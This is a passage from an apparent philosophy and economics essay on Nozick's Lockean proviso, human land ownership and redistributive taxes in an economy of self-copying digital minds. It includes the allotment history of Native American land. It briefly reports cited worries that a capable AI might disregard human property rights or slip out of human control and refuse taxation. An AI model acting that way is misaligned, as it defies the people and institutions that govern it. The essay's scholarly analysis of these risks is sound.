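The paper's main argument concerns animals. If some animals have rights, the proviso should protect them too, and most wild animals have gained nothing from private property to offset their losses. The reed warblers of Kiribati would therefore have a stronger claim than Teima. They would need a new home better than their old one to make up for the stress of moving. So even an undemanding proviso becomes very demanding when a rights-holder gets none of the usual benefits of property. A human who could not find work in a digital economy or afford anything it produced would be in much the same position as the warblers.

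Digital minds might have less protection under the proviso than humans or warblers. The paper considers a hen that breeders have altered so much that nothing similar would exist without private property. Her basic rights still protect her, but the proviso cannot, because it makes no sense to ask how she would fare in a world without property. If digital minds are like the hen, a poor copy that could no longer afford electricity would have no complaint under the proviso. Including digital minds in the baseline would also be awkward, because it would place them in a world where they could not have existed. Strictly speaking, no human alive today would have existed there either, but the paper replies that we can compare a human with someone sufficiently similar.

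### Can many separate owners violate it together?

If a digital mind owned a millionth of the world's land, its plot alone would make almost no difference to anyone. Nozick writes that an owner may not use a holding to put others below their baseline, whether "in coordination with others or independently of them". This covers a lone monopolist and a cartel, but it is less clear that it covers a million owners who have never communicated.

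*The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* argues that separate owners can violate the proviso together. Suppose Smith and Jones each own something that harms Adams. Neither holding alone would put him below his baseline, but together they do, and £10,000 would compensate him. The fairest solution is for each to pay £5,000, but both holdings are also just if Smith, or even a stranger, pays the whole amount. If nobody pays, both are unjust.

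This seems right, because otherwise a digital mind that owned all the water in a desert could escape the proviso by giving each well to a different copy of itself. But it gives every owner a reason to wait for someone else to pay, so with a million landowners, somebody would have to collect the money. Nozick says that the proviso will give the state little to do if markets never violate it, which suggests that even a minimal state could act if markets did violate it. The payments would look much like a tax on land to support the poor. Nozick could reply that they are not redistribution, because the owners' titles were always subject to this condition.

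### Weaker and stronger provisos

Some libertarians reject the proviso altogether. Kinsella, in *Down With the Lockean Proviso*, argues that only someone with a better claim to a resource can object to the first user's ownership, and no latecomer has one. Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, suggests that the proviso defeats its own purpose because private property is meant to prevent conflict over scarce things, yet the proviso restricts ownership precisely when things are scarce. Schwember and Loewe reply that such critics confuse owning with using. The owner of a well can let a thirsty traveller drink without giving up the well or having to fight over it.

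Rejecting the proviso does little harm if markets always offer people somewhere to work and live. But if digital minds owned all the land, they could lawfully order anyone without land off every piece of it.

The philosopher Eric Mack, in *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), bases his proviso on people's ownership of themselves, including their talents and energies, rather than on how their welfare compares with what it would be in a state of nature. Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, explains the idea with a story based on one of Mack's. Whenever Zelda reaches for an object, Adam uses a magic wand that he rightfully owns to push it out of her reach. He never touches her or anything she owns, but he makes her abilities useless, and Mack's proviso forbids this.

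Mack presumes that a working market satisfies his proviso, because it normally offers people plenty of ways to use their abilities. Someone can rebut the presumption by showing that her opportunities are strikingly narrower than supporters of the market would expect. Mack has monopolies and cartels in mind, but a human who can earn only 0.1 seems to have opportunities this narrow even if the digital minds compete fiercely.

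Rodgers would judge this complaint by what the natural world would have offered Eve. He imagines that a sudden ice age freezes her planet, and newcomers arrive in spaceships they built themselves, set up a market and refuse to hire her. In his view they do not violate the proviso, since she could do nothing useful on the ice before they came, and a right to a place in their market would be a claim on their labour. Humans among digital minds would be in a very similar situation, except that Eve's planet was already uninhabitable. If the newcomers had bought up a fertile planet, Rodgers's comparison with the natural world would support her. Bornschein (2018), in *The self-ownership proviso*, denies that self-ownership can justify any such limit on the use of property.

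Mark Friedman, on his blog Natural Rights Libertarian, defends the historical shadow without relying on a welfare baseline. He considers a stranded hiker who will die unless she breaks into an empty cabin. Without private property the cabin might never have existed, so the hiker may be no worse off than in a world without ownership, and Nozick's proviso doesn't clearly help her. Friedman argues that the first owners of natural resources took them on condition that they respect everyone's equal right of self-preservation, and that later owners inherit this condition. The hiker may therefore use the cabin, but only if the danger is clear and immediate and she has no other way to escape it, and she must fully compensate the owner afterwards. A human who earned only a tenth of her living costs could not meet this last requirement, because she could never repay what she used.

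Friedman therefore proposes to address lasting poverty by making a guaranteed minimum a condition of appropriation. He argues on Natural Rights Libertarian that property took away freedoms, such as grazing animals on common land, from people who had no choice in the matter. The minimum would go only to those who are poor through no fault of their own. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff objected that a proviso of this kind abandons people who are poor through their own irresponsibility, and Friedman accepts that the case for supporting them is much weaker. The farmer who sold her land for 80 and spent the money over twenty years might get nothing, but her children would qualify.

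Fabian Wendt's sufficiency proviso has a similar result but applies to the practice of private property as a whole. He writes on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the practice should ensure that everyone has enough resources to pursue projects of their own, if this is possible without defeating the point of having private property. People may get these resources from nature, by trade or as gifts. The proviso would probably give a human more than they need to survive. But digital minds can have projects too, and there could be a great many digital minds.

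*Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) argues that Wendt's reasoning about projects does not fit a proviso that sets the limit at a mere minimum. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* concludes that his argument for the proviso fails as it stands.

Left-libertarians go further and read the proviso as requiring equality. In the philosopher Daniel Russell's description, they agree that people own themselves but hold that owners of external property must compensate everyone else. One version would divide the value of natural resources equally, but copying limits how much this would help humans. Suppose that, in the worked example, every mind receives an equal share of the rent and every new copy counts as soon as it exists. The shares make copying more attractive, so it continues until there are about nine units of digital minds. A unit of humans then has about 0.53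 from wages and rent together, which is five times the landless wage but only about half of what it needs.

Spafford reaches the most radical conclusion, that practically nobody owns any natural resources. An owner can allow some uses and forbid others, and he thinks an owner can nearly always use this power to harm someone. In his example, an explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker wants to swim every day. A complete ban would benefit the hiker, because her sunscreen would spoil the only source of drinking water. But the explorer could permit one swim, which would spoil the water, and then forbid the rest. If owners must not have the power to harm others in this way, the explorer cannot own the waterfall. Digital minds could then never own the land, but the farmers would have had no right to sell it or keep others off it either.

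### A minimum that does not grow

Nozick's proviso gives humans the most if the baseline is common land without digital minds. In the worked example, landowners would have to raise the income of a unit of landless humans from 0.1 to 1, which would take 36 percent of the rent.

If digital minds then became ten times as productive, rent would rise tenfold and human wages would fall further, but the owners would have to pay humans only about 4 percent of the rent. Humans would still have 1, just enough to live on, while the economy produced ten times as much. As long as the owners kept paying, humans would have no claim to any of the growth or to own land again.

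## Can humans protect their holdings by private agreement or by a ban on sale?

Humans who still own land gain far more from growth than humans who depend on the proviso. In the worked example, humans who own 36 percent of the land have just enough to live on. If digital minds then become ten times as productive, the rent from that land rises from 0.9 to 9, while landless humans under the proviso would still have 1.

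Entitlement theory permits several ways for owners to keep land under human ownership, or at least to keep a share of the income, as long as participation is voluntary.

| Method | Who must agree | Does it bind heirs? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | The owner | No | The owner runs out of money, or an heir sells |
| Leasing | The owner and the tenant | Until the lease ends | The rent falls behind the market |
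| Trust | The owner and a trustee | Yes, while the trust lasts | The trustee is dishonest, or the trust ends |
| Covenant on land | Every owner whose land it covers | Yes, and later buyers too | Some owners stay out, or the members cancel it |
| Shares in digital firms | The buyer and seller of the shares | No | The gains go to the digital workers, or an heir sells |
| Buying only from humans | Each customer | No | Digital minds offer better or cheaper goods |

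### Keeping the land in the family

Refusing to sell is the simplest way to protect a holding, but the owner then needs another source of income. The bookkeeper needs $20 a day and has $11, of which $10 is rent from her field. If rents rose fivefold, as total rent does in the worked example, the field would bring in $50 a day, more than she needs. Until then, she is $9 a day short. She could borrow against the future rent, but if it rose later than she expected, the lender might take the field.

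Leasing lets a digital mind use the land while a human keeps the title. In Korinek's model, output doesn't depend on who owns the land, so a human landlord can collect the full rent. The danger is a long lease at a fixed rent, which at 999 years hardly differs from a sale. If an owner agrees to a rent of 0.5 and the land later yields 2.5, the tenant keeps four-fifths of the yield until the lease ends.

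An owner who fears that careless heirs would sell her land can put it in a trust. She transfers the land to a trustee, who must manage it for the people she names, such as her descendants. They receive the income but never own the land, so they cannot sell it. Entitlement theory permits this because they had no prior right to the land and she may attach conditions to a gift. She would also need to stop them from selling their right to the income. Otherwise an impatient grandson could sell decades of rent to a digital mind for cash.

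A trust that lasts for centuries will have many trustees, and one dishonest trustee can ruin it. Many legal systems also limit how long a trust may last, partly to stop the dead from controlling property forever.

### Agreements between neighbours

A covenant is a promise attached to land that binds whoever owns it later. The farmers in a valley could each promise never to sell to a digital mind and give their neighbours the right to enforce the promise. Nozick accepts such arrangements. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he notes that if all the landowners in a country adopted the same rule, it would have the same effect as a law. But he thinks such a coalition could not last, because outsiders would tempt some members to leave, even if the others boycotted those who left.

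Owners could be strongly tempted not to sign the covenant. At the earlier prices, a human buyer would pay 50 and a patient digital buyer up to 125, so an owner who signs gives up as much as 75 in sale value. As more owners sign, unrestricted land becomes scarcer, and those who haven't signed can charge more for theirs.

The farmers could agree that the covenant takes effect only once everyone has signed. Then nobody would risk being the only one to make the sacrifice. But every farmer would have a veto, and the last one to sign could demand a large payment.

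Even a complete covenant works only as long as its members want to enforce it. A digital buyer could offer 100 for every plot in the valley on condition that the owners cancel the covenant together. The owners could make this harder by giving an outside trust the right to enforce the covenant.

Courts might also refuse to enforce such covenants. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce covenants that kept Black families from buying homes. A covenant against digital minds with moral status would look uncomfortably similar, although its defenders could say it responds to how fast digital minds can copy themselves and accumulate wealth, not to prejudice. Nozick's theory allows owners to choose their buyers for good or bad reasons.

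### Owning the firms instead

Humans could also sell the land and buy shares in firms that employ digital minds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems would run and humans would own. It accepts that successful corporations of this kind would accumulate resources, but argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. If humans held the shares, at least some of these returns would go to them.

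Shares give humans a claim on a firm's assets but not on a self-owning worker. If the firm's profits depend on one digital engineer, she can ask for higher wages or leave. Humans would do better to buy shares in firms that own land, power stations or scarce hardware. If landowners collect the surplus, as in the worked example, shares in a landowning firm would be almost as good as land. But humans could sell the shares just as easily, and digital minds with a majority of the votes could change how the firm treated its human shareholders.

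### Buying only from humans

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an economy of autonomous AI agents, recommends "human-only" service zones. Under entitlement theory, customers could create something similar by refusing to buy from digital minds. But each customer would give up better or cheaper goods, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a small version of this choice. The model has two humans, one AI and one unit of wealth, and only the holder of the wealth can buy anything. Human 1 gets a benefit of 100 from buying the AI's services, or 5 from buying Human 2's. Human 2 gets 80 from buying the AI's services, or 100 from buying Human 1's. The AI gets 1,000 from keeping the wealth and doing its own work, but only 30 from hiring a human, so once it has the wealth it never spends it.

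If Human 1 buys from the AI, the benefit is 100 once and nothing afterwards. If Human 1 buys from Human 2, who then buys from Human 1, the wealth returns after two periods and Human 1 can spend it again. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now. The repeated purchases are worth

5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + ... = 5/(1 − γ²)

This exceeds 100 only if γ² is above 0.95, so γ must be above about 0.975. In that case, Human 1 should avoid the AI, even though it offers 20 times as much benefit per purchase.

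Yang and colleagues define their general model with a finite number of periods, but this formula requires trade to continue forever. If Human 1 knew which turn was the last, it would buy from the AI on that turn, because there would be no later purchases to protect. On earlier turns, waiting one more round is worth 5 + 100γ², which exceeds 100 under the same condition as before. A patient Human 1 would therefore boycott the AI until the last turn and then hand it all the wealth.

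The result also depends on how quickly the wealth returns. For someone who discounts at 5 percent a year, the repeated purchases are worth about 54 if each period lasts a year and more than 600 if it lasts a month. The same person would buy from the AI in the first case and from Human 2 in the second.

In this model, Human 1 can rely on Human 2, who prefers Human 1's services to the AI's. In a real economy, many people would be in Human 1's position, paying strangers. If the wealth had only a 90 percent chance of returning each time, even someone who did not discount the future would value the repeated purchases at 50. If it had to pass through 1,000 loyal people before returning, γ would have to be above about 0.99995 per period. Everyone might prefer a world in which all humans bought from one another, yet each would still gain by buying from the AI. A contract to prevent this would be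 even harder to enforce than a covenant, because someone would have to monitor everyone's purchases.

The model's single unit of wealth resembles land more than money, because the AI needs it to do its own work. An AI that took money and never spent it would be giving its services away. Humans might therefore protect their holdings with a narrower boycott, buying whatever digital minds sold but never giving land in exchange. This would work only as long as other humans also refused to sell their land for the money that digital minds had earned.

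### A human "reservation"

A legal ban would not require everyone to agree. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest prohibiting humans from transferring land and other fixed factors to AI entities, which would create what they call a human "reservation". Humans already own some of these resources, so they could go on using them however expensive they became. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that without a ban, impatient owners would be tempted to sell to digital minds offering higher prices.

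Energy needs separate treatment because people use it up. Humans would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, not just ownership of a stock. As an alternative, Korinek and Stiglitz mention a regular income that keeps pace with the prices of these resources. Korinek also lists steering technological progress as an option. All of this assumes that AI entities obey the law. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights, perhaps after a conflict over land, energy or minerals.

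The proposed ban is an inalienability rule, which lets someone own a thing but forbids its sale. A digital mind could not acquire the farmer's field even with her consent.

How much the ban would protect each human depends on whether humans could still sell land to one another. If they could, humans as a group would keep their land, but a few rich families might end up with all of it. A farmer who had to sell would also get less, because a human buyer might pay only 50 for her land. If nobody could sell to anyone, each owner would keep their land, but someone in the bookkeeper's position could raise money from it only by leasing it. Neither version would give any land to people who have none.

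Buyers would also look for ways around the law. A digital mind could lend a human the money to buy a farm and require him to follow its instructions, or it could take a 999-year lease or buy a company that owns land. To prevent this, the government would have to restrict loans, leases and shares as well, which would take away much more of the owners' freedom than a ban on sales alone.

Entitlement theory permits a covenant that keeps land in human hands but not a legislative ban on sale, even if both cover exactly the same fields. A farmer who signs the covenant exercises her right to decide what happens to her land, whereas the ban takes away part of that right without her consent. The digital buyer has no complaint in either case, since it never had a right to her field.

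A large majority in favour of the ban would not change this verdict. If 99 farmers out of 100 vote for it, the last one still has not consented. Nozick allows a small community that jointly owns its land to set rules for that land, but he denies that the citizens of a nation jointly own its territory. A group of humans could therefore buy a region together and refuse to sell any of it, but a parliament could not impose the same policy on existing owners.

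### Does a ban treat owners like children?

The farmer who sells land worth 50 to her for 80 may understand the deal perfectly. She prefers to have more money now, and the digital mind can make better use of the field. If the government stops the sale, both are worse off by their own judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's minimal state does not use its power to protect people from harming themselves. Nozick even rules out compulsory waiting periods and information programmes when he discusses how people might join experimental communities.

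Supporters of a ban can reply that it protects other people, such as the farmer's children, who had no say in the sale. But the children have no right to inherit, and the farmer could leave the farm to a charity instead. A ban based on the heirs' interests would have to prevent that bequest too.

A better reason for a ban on sale is the effect on other humans. If digital landowners spend their rent on more copies, the wages of landless humans fall, so a farmer who sells land to them helps to impoverish people who had no part in the deal. But this is a loss from competition, which Nozick does not count as a violation of rights.

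Korinek and Stiglitz give an economic reason to take such losses seriously. In an ideal market, workers would have insured themselves against automation before anyone knew who would lose from it. No such insurance was available, so compensating the losers brings the outcome closer to the one an ideal market would have produced. This argument supports compensation more directly than it supports a ban on sale. A follower of Nozick would object that nobody has to honour an insurance contract they might have signed but never did.

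Some owners might want the ban to apply to themselves. A farmer may sell because she expects her neighbours to sell anyway, even if she would prefer that nobody could. Stopping her would not be paternalistic, since it would help her get what she wants. But this does not justify stopping a neighbour who wants to sell regardless of what others do. A defender of entitlement theory would probably have to justify stopping him by appealing to the exception that Nozick left open for moral catastrophes.

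### What happened to Native American land

Native American land is one test of such restrictions. From 1790, US law prohibited private buyers from acquiring tribal land except under a treaty with the federal government. This gave tribes some protection against private fraud, but it also kept them from seeking a better offer from anyone else. They lost most of the continent anyway, through war and treaties often signed under pressure.

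The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many of the remaining reservations into individual plots, or allotments. According to the text in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Dawes Act (1887)*, the government would hold each plot in trust for the owner and the owner's heirs for 25 years and then grant full title. Any sale before then was void. The act therefore combined a temporary ban on sale with the forced division of common land.

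Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of 90 million, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. The encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act* gives the remaining land as 52 million acres, which implies a loss of 86 million.

Most of this land did not pass from a willing owner to a private buyer. nativeland.info's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* reports that about 60 million acres were "surplus" land, meaning what remained after the government had handed out the plots. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* explains that the government sold some of this surplus and paid the tribes, and opened the rest to settlers. Reservations that had not been divided lost land too. In NADP's *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), the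 historian E. A. Schwartz calculates that 47 undivided reservations and other tribal units lost more than 37 percent of their land between 1887 and 1904.

That leaves roughly 26 to 30 million acres, which owners presumably lost mainly through sales, unpaid taxes, mortgages and fraud. These causes are hard to separate because one often led to another. The Burke Act of 1906 allowed officials to end the trust early for people they considered "competent". The owner received a fee patent, a document granting full title, and the land could then be sold, mortgaged and taxed. *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) reports that by 1920 the government had issued more than 32,000 of these patents, covering 4.2 million acres, and that it had issued about 10,000 of them without the owner's consent.

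A Kiowa woman named Tsomah said in 1928 that she had taken her patent unwillingly and then had to sell the land to pay taxes and debts. On Nozick's account, her sale was not voluntary if the government had no right to impose the patent and the taxes that came with it, though it might look voluntary from the contract alone. In 1923 an appeals court accepted that freedom from taxation during the trust period was a property right that the government could not remove without consent. The commissioner of Indian affairs nevertheless took the position that people who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold their land had given up their rights.

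The early patents are better evidence of what happens when owners ask for the right to sell. In 1907 and 1908, McMillen reports, officials approved nearly every application. By 1908 the government had found that 60 percent of patent holders had lost their land. Even these owners did not all choose freely, because fraud was common. At the Otoe Agency, for example, two officials worked with a land dealer to persuade about two dozen people to apply.

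This record suggests that an inalienability rule can delay private sales, but that people may lose their land quickly once the rule ends. Such a rule can also demean the people it protects. In 1912, for example, one official argued that asking for full title was evidence of incompetence, because an owner could use the land just as well under the trust without paying taxes.

Many Native Americans nevertheless wanted to keep the restriction. Nez Perce leaders wrote in 1931 that trust protection was a property right they had received in exchange for their land and independence. If they were right, the restriction was closer to a covenant than to a ban, and under entitlement theory the government could not justly remove it without their consent.

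The comparison with digital minds is weak in one important respect. Native Americans faced a government that had conquered them, answered mainly to the settlers who wanted their land, and also acted as their trustee. Humans would begin with nearly all the property and write the first laws, and the digital minds in this scenario would acquire land only by buying it. The cases would be more alike if digital minds later gained a political majority, because they could then decide how long a human reservation lasted and which humans were competent to sell.

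## Could a patterned principle prevent the loss, and at what cost?

A ban on selling land keeps it in human hands by preventing trade. A tax would instead let digital minds buy whatever humans were willing to sell, and then give humans part of the income. The government would need a rule for how much to collect and who receives it, and any such rule is a patterned principle in the broad sense. The rule might guarantee every human a minimum, give humans a fixed share of output, or treat all minds equally.

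### What each pattern gives as digital minds improve

Suppose digital minds own all the land in the worked example, so a unit of humans earns 0.1 and needs 1. The government taxes rent to pay for one of the three patterns. The fixed share in the table is 20 percent of output, because that initially gives humans 1, the same as the minimum. Digital minds then become ten times as productive.

| Pattern | Human income when A_m = 10 | Part of all rent that humans receive | Human income when A_m = 100 | Part of all rent that humans receive |
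|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum of 1 | 1 | 36 percent | 1 | 4 percent |
| Fixed share, 20 percent of output | 1 | 36 percent | 10 | 40 percent |
| Equal share of rent for every mind | 0.53 | 10 percent | 0.50 | 1 percent |

The first two rows assume, as before, that landowners do not spend their remaining rent on extra copies.

The minimum takes a smaller share of rent as rent grows, just as payments under the proviso did. The share is largest at the start, when digital minds are only just productive enough to compete (A_m = 2). Humans then earn 0.5 and total rent is also 0.5, so the minimum would take all of the rent.

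*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* finds a similar contrast in a model where workers whom AI can replace lose and workers who complement it gain. The tax needed to keep the losers at their old wage rises at first and can later fall, although under some conditions it rises throughout the transition. The tax needed to maintain a fixed split between the two groups keeps rising.

Equal shares leave humans with about half of what they need, as the left-libertarian version of the proviso did. Higher productivity does not help humans because it only increases the number of digital minds, from about 9 units to 99.

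### A tax on capital that AI owns

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect governments to shift from taxing wages to taxing what people consume. Taxing consumption would stop working if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested nearly all their income, because human consumption would be a tiny part of the economy. They suggest taxing the AI systems' capital directly at that stage. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever humans take now cannot grow for later.

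In their model, a single AI owns all the capital, K. Each period, here a year, it produces A × K, where A also counts the capital that has not worn out. The AI spends d × K on its own goals. A tax at rate τ takes part of the rest for humans to consume, and the AI invests what remains:

Human income = τ(A − d)K

Next year's capital = (1 − τ)(A − d)K

Each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, both for the AI and for humans. The AI gives next year's satisfaction γ times the weight of this year's, and humans use the factor β. The AI's best plan is then to spend

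d = (1 − γ)A

so it always spends the fraction 1 − γ of its output. If γ is 0.98, it spends 2 percent. The tax does not change this fraction. It makes saving less rewarding, but it also makes the AI poorer in the future, which is a reason to save more, and with these preferences the two effects cancel out. Capital therefore grows by a factor of (1 − τ)γA each year.

A higher tax rate gives humans a larger part of each year's output but slows growth. If K₀ is the initial capital, human income in year t is

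τγA × K₀ × [(1 − τ)γA]^t

The government wants the highest discounted sum of human satisfaction. Leaving out the terms that do not contain τ, it maximizes

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The best rate is τ = 1 − β, where β measures human patience. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. The AI's productivity and goals don't affect it.

The best rate is higher if people are less willing to wait for extra consumption. Growth will make these people much richer later, so they would rather have more of the money now. In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood lower the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ), which measures this willingness to wait, from 1 to 0.5. The best rate becomes 1 − β^σ(γA)^(σ−1), which is about 10.6 percent when γA = 1.2.

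The following figures start from capital of 100 and use γA = 1.2 for both rates.

| Year | Human income at 4 percent | Human income at 10.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| 20 | 81 | 52 |

Human income grows by 15.2 percent a year at the lower tax rate and 7.3 percent at the higher one, so the lower rate gives people more income from about year 14. Someone who is old when the tax begins might reasonably prefer the higher rate.

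These taxes take a larger percentage of growth than their stated rates, because they apply to the capital itself as well as to its growth. Without a tax, capital of 100 would grow to 120 in the first year. The 4 percent tax takes 4.8, or 24 percent of the growth, and the higher rate takes 63 percent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore say in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that such a tax would have to cover everything an AI accumulates, not just its accounting profits.

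The results also depend on land and energy never limiting growth. If returns fell until γA was 1, a 4 percent tax would shrink both the AI's capital and human income by 4 percent a year.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a published comment on the paper, Weinzierl (2025) asks why an AI outside human control would let humans tax it. If humans were still in charge, he sees nothing radical about taxing capital, which most countries already do. He thinks such taxes also help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may matter more than some lost growth. But he doubts that a basic income is the best use of the money and suggests subsidizing work instead. In the worked example, the subsidy would have to be nine times the human wage.

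### What if the AI's welfare counts?

Korinek and Lockwood give the AI no weight in social welfare. This is reasonable in some of the cases they consider, such as a company whose few owners already have all they want. It is hard to defend when the AI is a digital mind with moral status, because the tax might take money the mind would have used to live longer or to support another mind.

They do not calculate what happens if the AI counts, but their model extends easily. Suppose the government gives the AI's satisfaction w times the weight of human satisfaction and discounts both at the human rate. The best tax is then

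τ = (1 − β) / (1 + wβ)

With equal weight (w = 1), the rate falls from 4 percent to about 2 percent. If the AI stands for 100 digital minds per human and each mind counts equally, w is 100 and the rate is 0.04 percent. Humans would then receive 0.05 in the first year instead of 4.8. Their income would grow by almost 20 percent a year after that, but would take about 113 years to overtake what the 4 percent tax would have paid.

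A government could reply that it owes more to its own citizens. Governments already tax foreign investors without giving their welfare equal weight. But this reply would not apply to digital minds that were also citizens.

### How a basic income can shrink to $99

A neutral rule can hurt humans even if nobody tries to maximize total welfare. Suppose a fund pays each of 8 billion humans $10,000 a year, or $80 trillion in all. Everyone agrees that the payment should not depend on what a mind runs on. If 800 billion digital minds then qualify and the fund stays the same size, each human and digital mind receives about $99. Keeping the original payment would require a fund 101 times as large.

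The figure of 800 billion is far above current forecasts. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives estimates for 2050 that range from almost none to billions, with medians in the low billions, and describes its analysis as highly speculative. With 2 billion digital minds, the fund would still pay $8,000.

But the payments would encourage copying. If a digital mind cost $200 a year to run and earned $150, another copy could support itself as long as the fund paid at least $50. At $50 each, 1.6 trillion minds would be sharing the $80 trillion.

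Shulman and Bostrom warn that an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the subsistence cost of a digital mind. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for humans, because most of it would go to minds with a low cost of living.

### Favouring humans or limiting copies

Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this outcome requires favouring humans over digital minds with equal status and greater need, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or combining the two.

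States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, so one could try to defend a human-only basic income on similar grounds. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals. Appealing to social ties would not reliably exclude digital minds, because people might feel closer to a digital colleague they talk to every day than to a human stranger on another continent.

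Limits on reproduction might be easier to apply fairly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any welfare system would soon go bankrupt, and governments would probably restrict the machine's use. If such a restriction is acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds. Parents might need a permit under a quota or have to post a bond large enough to support their children.

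At 4 percent interest, a $5,000 bond would cover a digital mind's $200 annual running cost indefinitely. But the mind would still claim its share of the basic income. To leave the fund no worse off, the parent would have to post $250,000, which would earn the full $10,000 every year.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share their vote with the duplicates. A basic income could follow the same rule. A digital mind that made 99 copies of itself would split its $10,000 into payments of $100, and nobody else would lose anything. The copies would bear the cost, although they had no say in how many were made.

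A quota on copying could also speed up digital minds' purchase of land, because without one most copies would have nothing left to save. If copying in the worked example stops when effective labour reaches 4, humans earn 0.25 instead of 0.1, which is only a quarter of what they need. Each unit of digital minds earns 2.5 and needs 1, so it can save up to 1.5 to buy land.

Entitlement theory would not allow the quota in any case, because a digital mind that copies itself on its own hardware takes nothing from anyone. The copies would threaten the basic income fund, but that fund exists only because the government taxed people without their consent.

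### Taxing rent instead of copies

In the worked example, a tax on each copy of a digital mind would greatly reduce output. Suppose the tax equals the subsistence cost, so that running a unit of digital minds costs 2 instead of 1. Copying then stops when effective labour reaches 6.25. The tax raises about 0.53, but output falls from 5 to 2.5. A 21 percent tax on rent would raise the same amount without reducing output, because the land would still be there and its owners would still want to use it.

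For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing rents, which they define broadly as returns above what is needed to induce an activity. They think such taxes could approach 100 percent without discouraging an AI's investment. Besides land, their examples include radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, unique datasets and monopoly profits. In practice, rents can be hard to identify. A heavy tax on rare earth deposits might discourage people from looking for new ones, and a large profit might only be the reward for taking a risk.

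If the government took all the rent in the worked example and gave it to humans, humans would have 2.6 even if digital minds owned all the land. That is the same amount humans would have if they owned all the land themselves.

Who bears the tax depends on when the government announces it. A 36 percent tax reduces the yield of the land in the earlier example from 2.5 to 1.6, so the land's value falls from 50 to 32 for the human owner and from 125 to 80 for the patient digital buyer. If the government announces the tax before the sale, the buyer pays less for the land and still earns 2 percent, so the seller bears the loss. If the announcement comes after the buyer has paid 125, the buyer loses 45 and can fairly complain that the government changed the rules. Announcing the tax early would therefore be fairer to digital minds. Humans as a group would get the money back, but those who own a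 lot of land would lose.

### Nozick's objections to patterns

Nozick's Chamberlain example suggests that maintaining any pattern requires continual interference in people's lives. Vallentyne (2012), in *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights*, replies that maintaining a minimum need not, because few people who start with fair shares in a moderately rich society will fall below it. This reply is weaker in an economy where nearly every landless human falls below the minimum every year.

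His better reply is that enforcing property rights also requires continual interference, since the state threatens anyone who uses land without the owner's permission. An annual tax on land is no more intrusive than a landlord's demand for rent.

Nozick also wrote that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor", which Essential Scholars (2023) presents as one of his arguments against redistribution. He reasoned that taking what someone earns in a given number of hours is like making them work those hours for somebody else. Vallentyne objects that people who pay income tax can usually choose their job and hours, and that those with enough wealth need not work at all. He adds that the argument applies only to earnings from labour, not to interest, profits or rents on natural resources.

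This strengthens the case for taxing digital landowners. Taxing the wages of ordinary digital workers would raise little, because a copy that earns only what it needs has nothing to spare. The revenue would have to come mainly from rent, which landowners receive whether or not they work.

A follower of Nozick could answer that the digital mind bought the land with its wages, so a tax on the rent takes the product of its past work. This is a good objection to a surprise tax on land it bought for 125. It fails if the tax was already in force when the digital mind bought the land, because it then paid only 80 and got what it paid for.

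Nozick would still object on behalf of the human who owned the land when the tax began. Vallentyne agrees that the tax would be unjust if she owned the land fully. But he argues that Nozick never shows that people can acquire full ownership. The right principle of acquisition might give people control of the land and the right to sell it, on condition that they pay certain taxes. That principle would be as historical as Nozick's. Nozick also can't object to ownership having conditions, because his proviso imposes one.

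According to Salsman, Nozick later amended his view of taxation as forced labour and came to support inheritance taxes. An inheritance tax would be badly suited to this problem, because it would take from human families in every generation but never from a digital owner that did not die.

### Does it matter that nobody made the land?

The philosopher Paul Forrester, in *Locke and George on Original Acquisition*, argues that people who improve land deserve only the value they add. A farmer who drains a marsh is entitled to the value the drainage adds, but not to what the undrained site would be worth. Following the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, Forrester concludes that the community should collect the full rental value of land, excluding improvements, as a tax.

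He explains this value with two kinds of land. A day's work produces 10 units on the better land and 6 on the worse. While some of the better land is free, nobody will pay to use it. Once people have claimed all of it, a worker can still earn 6 on the worse land, which is free, so an owner of better land can charge 4 in rent. The owner does nothing to produce those 4 units. Forrester argues that if taxing wages is like forced labour, so is charging this rent, because the worker must give part of what they produce to someone who did not make the land.

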